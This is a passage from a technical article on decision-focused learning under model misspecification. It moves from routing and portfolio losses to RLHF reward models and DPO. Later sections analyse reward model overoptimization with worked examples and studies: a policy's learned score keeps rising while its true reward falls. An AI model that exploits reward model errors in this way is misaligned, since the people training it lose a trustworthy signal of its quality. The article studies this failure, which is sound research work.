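This is called the backward perturbation-gradient (PG) loss. An analyst can compute it by solving the routing problem twice, once with the predicted costs and once with the shifted costs. The two solutions also give its gradient.

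Suppose two routes took 14 and 9 minutes on some day. The recorded travel time of the chosen route drops from 14 to 9 minutes as soon as the model predicts that the second route is faster. With h = 0.1, the PG loss instead falls in a straight line from 14 to 9 as the second route's predicted lead grows from zero to half a minute. Gradient methods can follow that slope. A smaller h makes the loss more accurate but steeper, and therefore harder to train on.

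The backward version never understates the recorded cost. A central version uses steps in both directions and is usually more accurate. A forward step understates the cost, and Gupta and Huang suggest that this understatement, together with large steps, may explain why an older forward-step loss performed poorly.

In the misspecified two-road problem, minimizing the backward loss with h = 0.1 gives a θ of about −0.03 and a regret of 0.0005. The remaining error in θ is roughly proportional to h. Gupta and Huang let h shrink like n^(−1/2) and assume that the decisions form a polytope. They prove that the expected cost of the model that minimizes the loss then exceeds the best in the class by at most order n^(−1/2), even if the class does not contain f*.

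The proof assumes that the predictions have a smooth probability density given the recorded costs. Linear predictions of 40 road costs from five features have no such density, because they lie in a five-dimensional slice of a 40-dimensional space. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the paper's routing experiments, although Gupta and Huang say the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

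The guarantee also applies to the exact minimizer of the PG loss. This loss is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a worse point. No efficient method could avoid this in every case, because the underlying problem is NP-hard.

### The experiments with PG losses

Gupta and Huang compared PG losses with least squares, SPO+ and several other substitutes, using linear models throughout. In the problem of whether to act, they varied the slope of the expected cost beyond x = 0.55. A slope of −4 makes the linear model correct, and a slope of zero gives the version described above. They repeated each simulation 100 times.

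When the line was correct, every method had regret below 0.6% of the best possible gain with only 20 records, so the choice of method hardly mattered. As the model became more wrong, the regret of SPO+ rose almost as fast as that of least squares, while the regret of the PG losses rose more slowly. In the most misspecified case, only the regret of the PG losses went to zero as records accumulated. SPO+ did worse as the noise became less symmetric, but misspecification hurt it even when the noise was symmetric.

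On a 5 × 5 grid with random road costs, the PG losses did about as well as the best convex substitutes. Gupta and Huang then made the task harder by adding two good routes, one safe and one risky. A single feature determines which is better. They report a significant advantage for the PG losses on this version. The table shows the average regret of the backward loss, as a percentage of the cost of the best policy, over four values of h between 0.001 and about 0.4.

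| Noise in road costs | 800 records | 1,600 records |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8–5.0% | 4.6–4.8% |
| Uniform, proportional to cost | 7.2–7.6% | 6.8–7.1% |

The choice of h made little difference. The formula printed for the other roads would give many of them lower costs than the planted ones, so the simulation presumably used a plus sign where the paper has a minus.

They also chose portfolios of 12 industry indices using the previous month's returns with added noise. All methods had substantial regret, but the PG losses had clearly less than the others. They drew both training and test cases at random from the same 120 or so months, a single ten-year period, so the result is weak evidence of how the portfolios would do in later years.

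The comparison favours the PG losses in two ways. Their training started from the SPO+ solution, and Gupta and Huang tuned h on held-out records while leaving the other methods at their recommended settings. The experiments also leave out flexible models. In the problem of whether to act, a cubic fitted by least squares would have removed most of the error that the PG losses were meant to correct.

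### Setting a target for the average cost

In *Addressing misspecification in contextual optimization*, Bennouna, Amin and colleagues (2024) propose another way to reach best-in-class performance. They measure misspecification by the regret of the best decisions the model class can induce, rather than by the class's distance from f*. Doubling every prediction changes the distance but not the decisions, so distance is a poor guide to how much a wrong model harms decisions.

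Bennouna and colleagues motivate their method with a choice among three options that cost 1, 2 and 2. The model allows only two predictions, (10, 1.1, 1) and (1, 3, 100). Only the second leads to the right choice, but least squares picks the first because it is much closer to the true costs. They write that SPO+ also picks the first, but this is a mistake, because the SPO+ loss is 19 for the first prediction and zero for the second.

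The failure does occur with other numbers. Suppose the true costs are 10, 11 and 20, and the model can predict only (10, 11, 11) or (10, 9.9, 20). The first prediction leads to the right choice, but its SPO+ loss is 8, compared with 1.2 for the second. Minimizing either SPO+ loss or squared error selects the second prediction, which leads to an option that costs 1 more than the best one.

Their own loss starts from a target β for the average true cost. For each θ, it compares two averages of predicted cost:

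1. the lowest that any policy can reach
2. the lowest that any policy can reach if its average true cost must not exceed β.

The loss is the lowest predicted cost among policies that meet the target, minus the lowest predicted cost among all policies. It is zero if the policy with the lowest predicted cost meets the target. In the three-option example with β = 1, only the first option meets the target. Under the prediction (10, 1.1, 1), choosing the first option instead of the third raises the predicted cost from 1 to 10, so the loss is 9. Under (1, 3, 100), the first option has the lowest predicted cost, so the loss is zero.

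If β equals the best-in-class cost and the predictions almost never produce ties, the parameters that minimize this loss are exactly those that minimize the true cost. This holds whether or not the class contains f*. The analyst does not know the best-in-class cost, so she tries a range of values for β and keeps the parameters whose decisions have the lowest cost on separate records.

For linear models, Bennouna and colleagues also prove that every point where the loss is flat is a global minimum. Predicting zero for every cost gives a loss of zero, but this solution is useless because it makes every policy look equally good. They avoid it by running gradient descent on a logarithmic version of the loss. That version also falls towards zero as its variables grow without limit, so descent may never reach a solution. Their result therefore assumes that the search has a limit point. The assumption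 matters because an efficient method that always finds the best linear model would be difficult to reconcile with the NP-hardness result.

Bennouna and colleagues describe the guarantee for the PG losses as only local. The published version of Gupta and Huang's paper covers the global minimum but does not show that training finds it. Neither paper unconditionally guarantees that a practical algorithm will reach the best in class.

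Bennouna and colleagues simulate costs that depend on 31 products of five features, using a model that omits some of those products. They report that their method beats least squares and SPO+ once the misspecification is reasonably high. Similarly, when the target is set at the best-in-class cost, their bound on sampling error weakens as the model gets closer to inducing optimal decisions.

### Mixed and robust training

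Some researchers combine the prediction loss and the decision loss. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) starts training in the direction halfway between the gradients of the two losses, then shifts towards the decision loss. The prediction loss helps early in training, when predictions are too inaccurate for the decision loss to give useful guidance. The shift matters if the model is misspecified, because a fixed mixture would keep the parameters away from the best ones in the model class, however much data the analyst had.

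*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) instead removes part of the prediction error from the gradient. The constraints that bind at the current decision determine which errors could change that decision, and training ignores the rest. In most of the paper's tests, on simulated linear problems and one real quadratic problem, the method lowered both regret and training time.

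Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, change the decision rule as well as the training. Their rule minimizes

ŷᵀw + (γ/2) · ‖w‖²,

which amounts to preparing for the worst prediction error up to some size. A larger γ means more caution. They train the model for this rule and then use the same rule to make decisions.

With two roads, the rule splits traffic between them when their predicted costs differ by less than γ, and otherwise sends all of it down the road with the lower predicted cost. The decision therefore changes gradually as the predicted costs change, which makes gradient methods usable. A company can split its shipments or portfolio this way, but a single driver has to choose one road.

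In experiments on transportation and portfolios, the method had the lowest or nearly the lowest regret. Its lead was clearest with few records, many decision variables or a badly wrong model. Tan and colleagues also give a convex substitute for their loss. They prove it consistent when γ is below a certain threshold, but above that threshold, training can produce a predictor that stays suboptimal even with unlimited data. The proof also relies on predictions proportional to the true mean costs, which a misspecified model class may not contain.

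### Choosing by held-out cost

An analyst who cannot tell which of these methods suits her problem can compare them on records she did not use for fitting. For each of these records, she feeds the features to every fitted model, finds the decision it induces, and looks up what that decision would have cost. She then picks the method with the lowest average cost. The candidates should include a flexible model fitted by least squares, not just different ways of fitting the same simple model.

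A small held-out sample is enough to detect large differences between rules. In the problem of whether to act, the linear ETO rule has a regret of about 0.06 per case. With 200 held-out records, the number Gupta and Huang used for tuning, this is about three standard errors. The cubic's regret is less than a tenth as large, and detecting it at two standard errors would take about 1,400 records. A difference too small to detect may not justify a more complicated method.

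The chosen method's average cost is likely to be too optimistic, because she picked the method for its low average. To estimate its true cost, she needs a third set of records. Gupta and Huang, for example, evaluated their final models on 10,000 fresh cases.

Like IEO itself, the comparison requires knowing the cost of every decision a candidate might recommend, including decisions nobody took. Liu adds that dropping the best possible cost from the decision loss, a common shortcut, is valid only when costs are fully observed.

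If the records cover only the routes that drivers took, the ranking of methods depends on the model the analyst uses to estimate the missing costs. A method that shares this model's errors may look better than it is. The analyst can avoid this problem by trying the methods on randomly chosen days and comparing the actual costs of the drivers' journeys, if she can measure those costs and accept some bad routes.

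## Reward models as estimate-then-optimize

The standard way to train a language model with a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has the same two stages as ETO.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. It produces two responses to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model links these choices to a true reward r*(x, y), the value of response y to prompt x:

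P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A response with a reward 1 higher than another's wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a reward 2 higher wins 88%.

The developer does not know r*, so she trains a reward model r_φ, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. If yᵢ⁺ is the preferred response in comparison i and yᵢ⁻ is the other, she chooses φ by maximum likelihood:

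maximize (1/n) Σ log σ( r_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ).

If people preferred one response to another in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(73/27), or about 1. The data don't determine the level of the rewards, because adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the differences unchanged.

In the second stage, she trains a policy π, which gives the probability of each response to each prompt. The aim is to

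maximize E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model and the average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses that people compared, where the reward model is most likely to be accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. If the policy can take any form, the best one is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_φ(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

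where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives one response 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer one has a reward 1 higher. Training raises its probability to 23% if β = 1 and to 94% if β = 0.2.

### The parts of the general theory

| General theory | In the shop | In reward-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | exponential distributions | rewards that the network can represent, with the Bradley-Terry formula |
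| Estimation criterion | likelihood of recorded demand | likelihood of recorded judgments |
| Decision | the order | the policy |
| Regret | extra expected cost | J(π*) − J(π) |

Here J(π) = E[r*(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) is the same objective with the true reward in place of the learned one, and π* is the policy that maximizes it. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang et al., 2026) defines regret this way and stresses that π* depends on the true reward even when that reward is outside the learner's reward class. The learner in that paper observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons, but the definition also applies here.

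The shop could order any quantity, but a developer can train only policies that her network can represent. This policy class may not contain π*, even if the reward model is perfect. The shop would face a similar limit if its supplier sold stock only in crates of 50.

### Other sources of reward

Developers also use rewards that don't come from a fitted model of human judgment. A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run code against tests, and a language model can grade a response against a written rubric. Developers rarely publish how much of their training uses each source, so it is hard to estimate how much depends on learned reward models today. Recent research still treats learned reward models as important. Hong and colleagues say that penalized objectives like the one above arise in modern post-training, and the 2026 version of *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference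 Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls RLHF an important method for improving language models.

A checkable reward removes the estimation stage, but the reward can still be wrong. For example, code can pass every test and be hard to maintain. Rubrics don't always replace reward models. Rafailov and colleagues mention developers who have a language model compare responses using a rubric and then use those comparisons as training data. This pipeline is the same as before, except that a language model judges the responses instead of a person.

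### Two ways to be wrong about human values

A reward model can be wrong about human values either because the class of rewards cannot express r* or because the Bradley-Terry formula is false.

In the first case, people's judgments follow the formula exactly, but no setting of φ reproduces the reward behind them. Hong and colleagues measure this error by the largest gap, over all prompts and responses, between r* and the closest reward in the class. This measure can exaggerate the harm, because a gap that is the same for every response to a prompt has no effect on the policy.

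Some error of this kind is almost certain, because a finite network has to summarize everything that makes a text good or bad in one number. Developers have also used reward models much smaller than the policies they train. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known example from 2022 in which the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion. Some aspects of quality, such as whether medical advice suits the person who asked for it, may also depend on facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the response.

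In the second case, the class contains r*, but people's choices don't follow from it in the assumed way. The Bradley-Terry formula requires the log-odds of choices to add up, so if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. This can fail when judges have different priorities. Suppose half care only about accuracy and half only about tone. A is more accurate than B but has the same tone, and B has a better tone than C but is equally accurate. If each group picks the response it favours 95% of the time, and chooses at random when it has no preference, people prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time but A to C 95% of the time, and no single reward matches all three figures.

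Judges also make mistakes, some of them systematic. If people tend to choose confident answers over correct ones, a reward model will learn to reward confidence, even with unlimited data and an unlimited model class. A larger network can reduce error caused by a limited model class, but it can't correct this error, because the judgments used for training are biased.

### Why direct preference optimization is not IEO

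Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons in a single stage, without a separate reward model. This makes it look like IEO. But Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the two formulas above, and the derivation shows that it uses the same criterion as ordinary reward modelling:

1. Take the logarithm of the formula for the best policy and solve for the reward that would make a given policy π_θ the best one:

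   r(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

2. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels.

3. Put this difference into the Bradley-Terry likelihood:

   maximize (1/n) Σ log σ( β log( π_θ(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ) ) − β log( π_θ(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ) ) ).

The result is the likelihood from the first stage of RLHF, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of r_φ. In the earlier example with two responses and β = 1, DPO fits a policy whose implied reward difference is ln(73/27), which again gives the better response a probability of about 23%. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as fitting a reparametrized Bradley-Terry model.

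DPO is a form of ETO in which the policy class also serves as the reward class. It saves a stage of computation but still chooses parameters by how well they predict judgments. IEO would instead choose the φ whose policy π_φ has the highest true value J(π_φ).

Shi and colleagues analyze training the reward model to maximize J(π_φ) directly, assuming the policy class can express the best policy for every reward in the reward class. Each step towards a higher J(π_φ) also reduces the squared error in the reward differences between pairs of responses drawn from π_φ. Likelihood instead measures errors in predicted choice probabilities on the pairs people compared. An error on responses that the trained policy often gives but people seldom compared therefore affects J a lot but the likelihood very little. The obstacle to using J directly is that it depends on r*, which nobody can observe.

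In economics, Gans (2026) examines a similar distinction in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asking whether training should aim only at accurate probabilities, with preferences applied afterwards, or should build the preferences in. He classes RLHF as building them in, because human preferences shape the model that users receive. RLHF can still be called ETO, because that term depends only on how the developer fits the reward.

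### When the reward class or the policy class is too small

Two-stage training and DPO maximize the same likelihood over different model classes, so either can do better when its class is closer to the truth. Shi and colleagues compare them assuming that the Bradley-Terry formula is true, comparisons are unlimited and every optimization is exact. Their results therefore apply to errors caused by limited model classes, not to errors caused by feedback that doesn't follow the formula.

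| | Policy class contains π* | Policy class too small |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains r* | both reach π* | two-stage training is at least as good |
| Reward class too small | DPO is at least as good | either can win |

One small example covers two of these cases. Two good responses have a reward of 1 and a bad one has a reward of 0, and the starting model produces each with probability one third. Suppose first that the policy class is too small because it forces the log-probability of the bad response to lie halfway between those of the two good ones. DPO trains on comparisons in which people prefer each good response to the bad one. But raising the first good response above the bad one pushes the second below it, and the two effects cancel exactly. DPO therefore leaves the policy unchanged, and the bad response keeps its probability of one third.

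Two-stage training learns the true rewards and then looks for the best policy in the class. With β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives the same good response almost every time, which loses variety but practically eliminates the bad response. With β above 1/3, the penalty outweighs the gain, and two-stage training leaves the policy unchanged too.

Suppose that the policy can take any form but the reward model has to score the bad response halfway between the good ones. The same cancellation then occurs in the first stage, so maximum likelihood assigns all three responses the same reward and the second stage has nothing to optimize. DPO doesn't have this restriction and finds π*. With β = 0.1, a reward model fitted according to the decisions it leads to would also do well here, by falsely scoring one good response far above the other.

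If the reward and policy classes are both too small but represent the same reward differences, DPO and two-stage training produce the same policy. Shi and colleagues show that in this case both can be beaten by online DPO, which collects new comparisons on responses from the policy as it trains. But when only the policy class is too small, online DPO may still do worse than two-stage training, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to the true objective.

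They also tested these cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was restricted. It lost when only the reward model was restricted, and also when both were, which they attribute to a very weak reward model in that case. These results match the theory, but the model was small, there were only three random seeds, and the judgments came from a known scorer instead of people.

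It is unclear which case is typical of large models. Shi and colleagues argue that, at a given size, the policy has the harder task. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to choose each word based on how the rest of the response is likely to turn out. But the policy is often the larger network.

### How the choice of comparisons affects DPO

When no policy in the class fits all the judgments, the outcome of DPO depends on which pairs people compared. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with unlimited data DPO chooses the implied reward r in its class that minimizes

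Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL( true choice probabilities ‖ choice probabilities under r ),

where n(x, y, y′) is the number of comparisons of that pair and the sum runs over all pairs. This is the limit that ETO reaches with any wrong model, except that the developer's choice of pairs sets the weights.

In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the starting model gives each equally often. The policy class has one parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so making B more likely relative to C makes A less likely relative to C. If nearly all comparisons are between B and C, DPO mostly learns that B is better than C. It then makes B more likely and A, the best response, less likely, which lowers the average true reward below that of the starting model.

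The table shows separately calculated results for β = 1. In the second row, the other 10% of comparisons are divided equally between the remaining pairs.

| Training | Probability of A | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between B and C | 16% | 1.87 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 48% | 2.17 |
| AuxDPO | 51% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage, with the true rewards | 66% | 2.42 |

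In the second row, comparing different pairs would help, but more data would not, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Two-stage training avoids the problem only because its reward class is assumed to contain the true rewards. If its reward model had the same restriction as the policy, two-stage training would produce the same policies as DPO.

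As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data an extra adjustable score and adds it to the implied reward in the likelihood. A penalty keeps these scores from absorbing any part of the reward that the policy class could act on. In the example, the true rewards (3, 2, 1) split into (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the policy class can act on, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which the extra scores absorb. This gives θ = −0.5 whichever pairs people compared.

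The theory behind AuxDPO is accurate when β is large, which keeps the policy close to the starting model. With β = 5, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.10, and the best value is −0.11. With β = 1, AuxDPO moves the policy only half as far as it should.

Gopalan and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on a general set of preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO is large, but the main comparisons cover only DPO and its variants, so they do not show whether AuxDPO comes close to two-stage training in practice.

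### Limited comparisons

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, add sampling error to the comparison. They assume that the Bradley-Terry formula holds, that rewards are linear in d_R features and that the logarithms of the policy's probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from a normalizing term. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they measure regret by the true reward alone, without the penalty. If both classes are correct, the regret from sampling error is of order

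- √(d_R/n) for two-stage training
- d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Both methods also lose some reward because the penalty constrains the policy. A smaller β reduces that loss but increases DPO's sampling error. Setting β to about √(d_P/n) balances the two and gives DPO a rate of √(d_P/n). Which method does better then depends mainly on whether the reward or the policy needs more parameters.

Nika and colleagues next suppose that the reward class is wrong, but that some reward in it is within ε of r* for every response. Their bound for two-stage training rises by 2ε, however many comparisons the developer collects. For DPO, the extra term is at most 2ε and also at most a constant times

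β · KL(best policy in the class‖π*).

They conclude that DPO can make this term vanish by lowering β as data accumulate.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that the policy class contains π*, in which case the divergence is already zero and DPO has the right model. Without that assumption, lowering β may not help. As β falls, the log-probability that π* gives to inferior responses falls roughly in proportion to 1/β, so the divergence can grow as fast as β shrinks. The 2ε is also only an upper bound, and two-stage training may do much better if the errors don't change which responses look best.

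Shi and colleagues find that two-stage training can have an advantage even when the reward and policy classes are both correct and have the same number of parameters. In their example, a response has two words, and only k of the d features of the first word affect its reward. Reward learning can use this sparsity to estimate reward differences with squared error of order k · log(d)/n. The best choice of first word also depends on the second word, which makes all d features relevant to the policy, so DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward model's rate is about 14 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants.

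The fast rate requires a search over sets of features that is usually too slow. For a practical estimator, they prove only a rate of √(k · log(d)/n). Their lower bound for DPO applies once n is at least of order d², and at such sample sizes this practical rate is no better than d/n. The proof therefore doesn't show that a practical reward model would beat DPO. But in their experiments with between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models based on GPT-2 recovered preferences better than DPO did as data became scarcer.

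## The case for training reward models on their decisions

The strongest argument for decision-aware reward training is that every reward model is wrong about human values in some respect, and more data won't fix that. A company can collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons, enough that this lasting error should outweigh the sampling error. That would put the reward model in the severe regime, where IEO beats ETO, so developers should choose its parameters for the policy they produce.

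### Three responses and one feature

A made-up example illustrates the argument. Responses a, b and c to a prompt have true rewards of 0, 1 and −5. The reward model scores each response as θ times a single feature, which is 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. The policy always gives the response with the highest score. Of the comparisons, 95% are between a and b and 5% are between b and c, and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

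Under this reward model, b leads a by θ and c leads b by θ. Every comparison is therefore a vote on θ. People prefer b to a 73.1% of the time and c to b 0.25% of the time, so the share of votes for a positive θ is

0.95 · 0.731 + 0.05 · 0.0025 = 0.695.

Maximum likelihood estimation sets σ(θ) equal to this share, so θ = 0.82. The policy then picks c, the worst response, no matter how many comparisons there are.

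| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Response chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, θ = 0.82 | 95% | c | 6 |
| Any negative θ | 5% | a | 1 |
| A free reward for each response | 100% | b | 0 |

A negative θ predicts people's choices worse than a coin toss and still gives the better policy, because it avoids c.

The developer can discover this from the comparisons she already has. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she can infer from the log-odds of the choices that b is 1 better than a and 6 better than c. So a must be 5 better than c, although nobody compared the two. She needs only evidence that b beats c more often than it beats a, not precise estimates. A thousand comparisons would be plenty, because b would win about 73% of its 950 contests with a and very probably all or nearly all of its 50 contests with c.

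This inference adds log-odds, so it depends on the Bradley-Terry model. If that model is false, she would need direct comparisons of a with c.

Fitting to the decision is useful here only if the developer has to keep the one-feature model. Otherwise, she can use the three rewards she estimated separately, and the policy then picks b. She could also add the square of the feature, since 4.5 times the feature minus 3.5 times its square reproduces all three rewards. Real reward models are harder to repair, because almost every response is new and the network has to generalize from other responses.

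Gans also gives a two-point example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward looks predictive in training. He attributes such failures to features that people favor when choosing between responses but that have no value in themselves.

### True reward that rises and then falls

In practice, a penalty keeps the policy near the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives a and b 49.5% of the time each and c 1% of the time. The table shows what happens with θ = 0.82 as the developer lowers the penalty β.

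| β | Probability of c | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 34% | 1.08 | −1.08 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.63 | −4.92 |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces a with b. Heavier training finds c. The score rises throughout, so it gives no warning.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this pattern in language models. Human judgments were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the "gold" reward, which was treated as the true one. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of them, and the other 10% were held out. The policy then maximized the learned reward, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling,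 which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward gained under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants and β is no longer the penalty. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

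If the errors in the learned reward were independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where the reward model's rules stop working. For example, longer answers may be better within the range people compared but worse beyond it.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes how win rates judged by GPT-4 change with distance from the starting model.

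These experiments support the claim that model error matters, but they don't show that sampling error is negligible. In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models did better with the same data, and more data helped a reward model of fixed size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. This peak grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model without label noise, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%.

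On this evidence, gold reward was still rising at 300,000 comparisons, whereas it would have levelled off if only model error were left. But the gains were slow, since going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises √(log M) by only 9%. The theory that Aouad and colleagues use to explain the formula gives every response its own independent reward, so each comparison gives information only about the responses in it, and there are always more responses to learn about. The three-response example had only one parameter to learn. Whether a developer has "very many" comparisons depends on how much there is to learn from them, and for a large network 300,000 may not be many.

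### Accurate reward models and poor policies

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The three responses show why. If the share of comparisons between b and c fell from one in 20 to one in 1,000, the reward model's expected log-loss would fall from 0.061 to 0.0013 above the lowest possible, but the policy would still pick c.

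Conversely, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that an imperfect reward may still lead to the right choice, and uses a margin condition to bound the regret. How often each case occurs is an empirical question.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies, for a total of 90 pairs of models. For each pair, they measured the copy's accuracy, which is the share of response pairs it ranked correctly, and how much of the possible gain in gold reward a policy trained on the copy achieved.

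The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, run without a penalty. Accuracy was a useful guide, but copies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Testing accuracy on responses from the model being trained did not reliably help, as the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose slightly to 0.65 for PPO.

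Wen and colleagues also calculate what accuracy should imply if errors are independent and normal. They solve their equations numerically, but the solution has a simple form. At accuracy A, the real share of the apparent gain is cos²(πA), so half the gain is real at 75% accuracy and 98% of it is real at 95% accuracy. The one-feature model above also ranks 95% of the compared pairs correctly, yet its policy loses reward because its error is largest where its score is highest. Some of the 90 pairs clearly departed from the formula too.

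Their design probably understates this danger because it flips labels at random, which weakens the recorded preferences but doesn't reverse them unless more than half are flipped. A bias shared by human judges can reverse them.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why accuracy can be a misleading measure of a reward model. Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely if they score above the policy's average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as long.

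To test this, they trained five reward models by ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood. The models differed in how many prompts had response pairs from the starting policy ("on-policy" pairs) and how many had pairs from an existing data set. An established reward model supplied the true ranking. A sixth reward kept that ranking but moved the scores closer together. The table shows four of the six rewards and the true reward, all on the same scale.

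| Reward | Variance of scores | Accuracy, on-policy pairs | Accuracy, existing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% on-policy training | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% on-policy training | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy three times with each reward. The squeezed reward raised true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for the variance of the scores, −0.51 for accuracy on existing pairs and 0.94 for variance and accuracy combined.

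The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed reward, which the experimenters built to be accurate and slow to train with. The correlation also concerns the speed of training. With enough training and no penalty, the squeezed reward leads to the same best response as the true reward, whereas training on the learned rewards made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes could make it fall. For best-of-n, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The experiment therefore supports judging a reward model together with the training it will be used in, which is a weaker conclusion than that likelihood picks the wrong parameters.

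Benchmark studies disagree about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict performance in best-of-n sampling. For RLHF, performance also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, finds rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two older benchmarks did worse. Its coefficients are all odd multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it ranked just six reward models. With six, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so these figures are weak evidence either way.

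Some of the 2022 evidence favours ordinary fitting. Gao and colleagues found weak support for their suspicion that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

### Refitting on the policy's own responses

Perhaps likelihood is a good enough criterion and the comparisons are the problem. In the three-response example, only 5% of the comparisons involved c, the response that training made common. The developer could train a policy, collect new comparisons between its responses and fit θ again.

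Suppose she does this with β = 0.1 and the starting model that rarely gives c. After the first fit, the policy almost always gives c and otherwise gives b, so nearly all new comparisons of different responses are between b and c. If she fits θ to these alone, it drops to −6 and the policy switches to a. The next comparisons are almost all between a and b, so θ rises to 1 and the policy returns to c. The policy's regret keeps alternating between 1 and 6.

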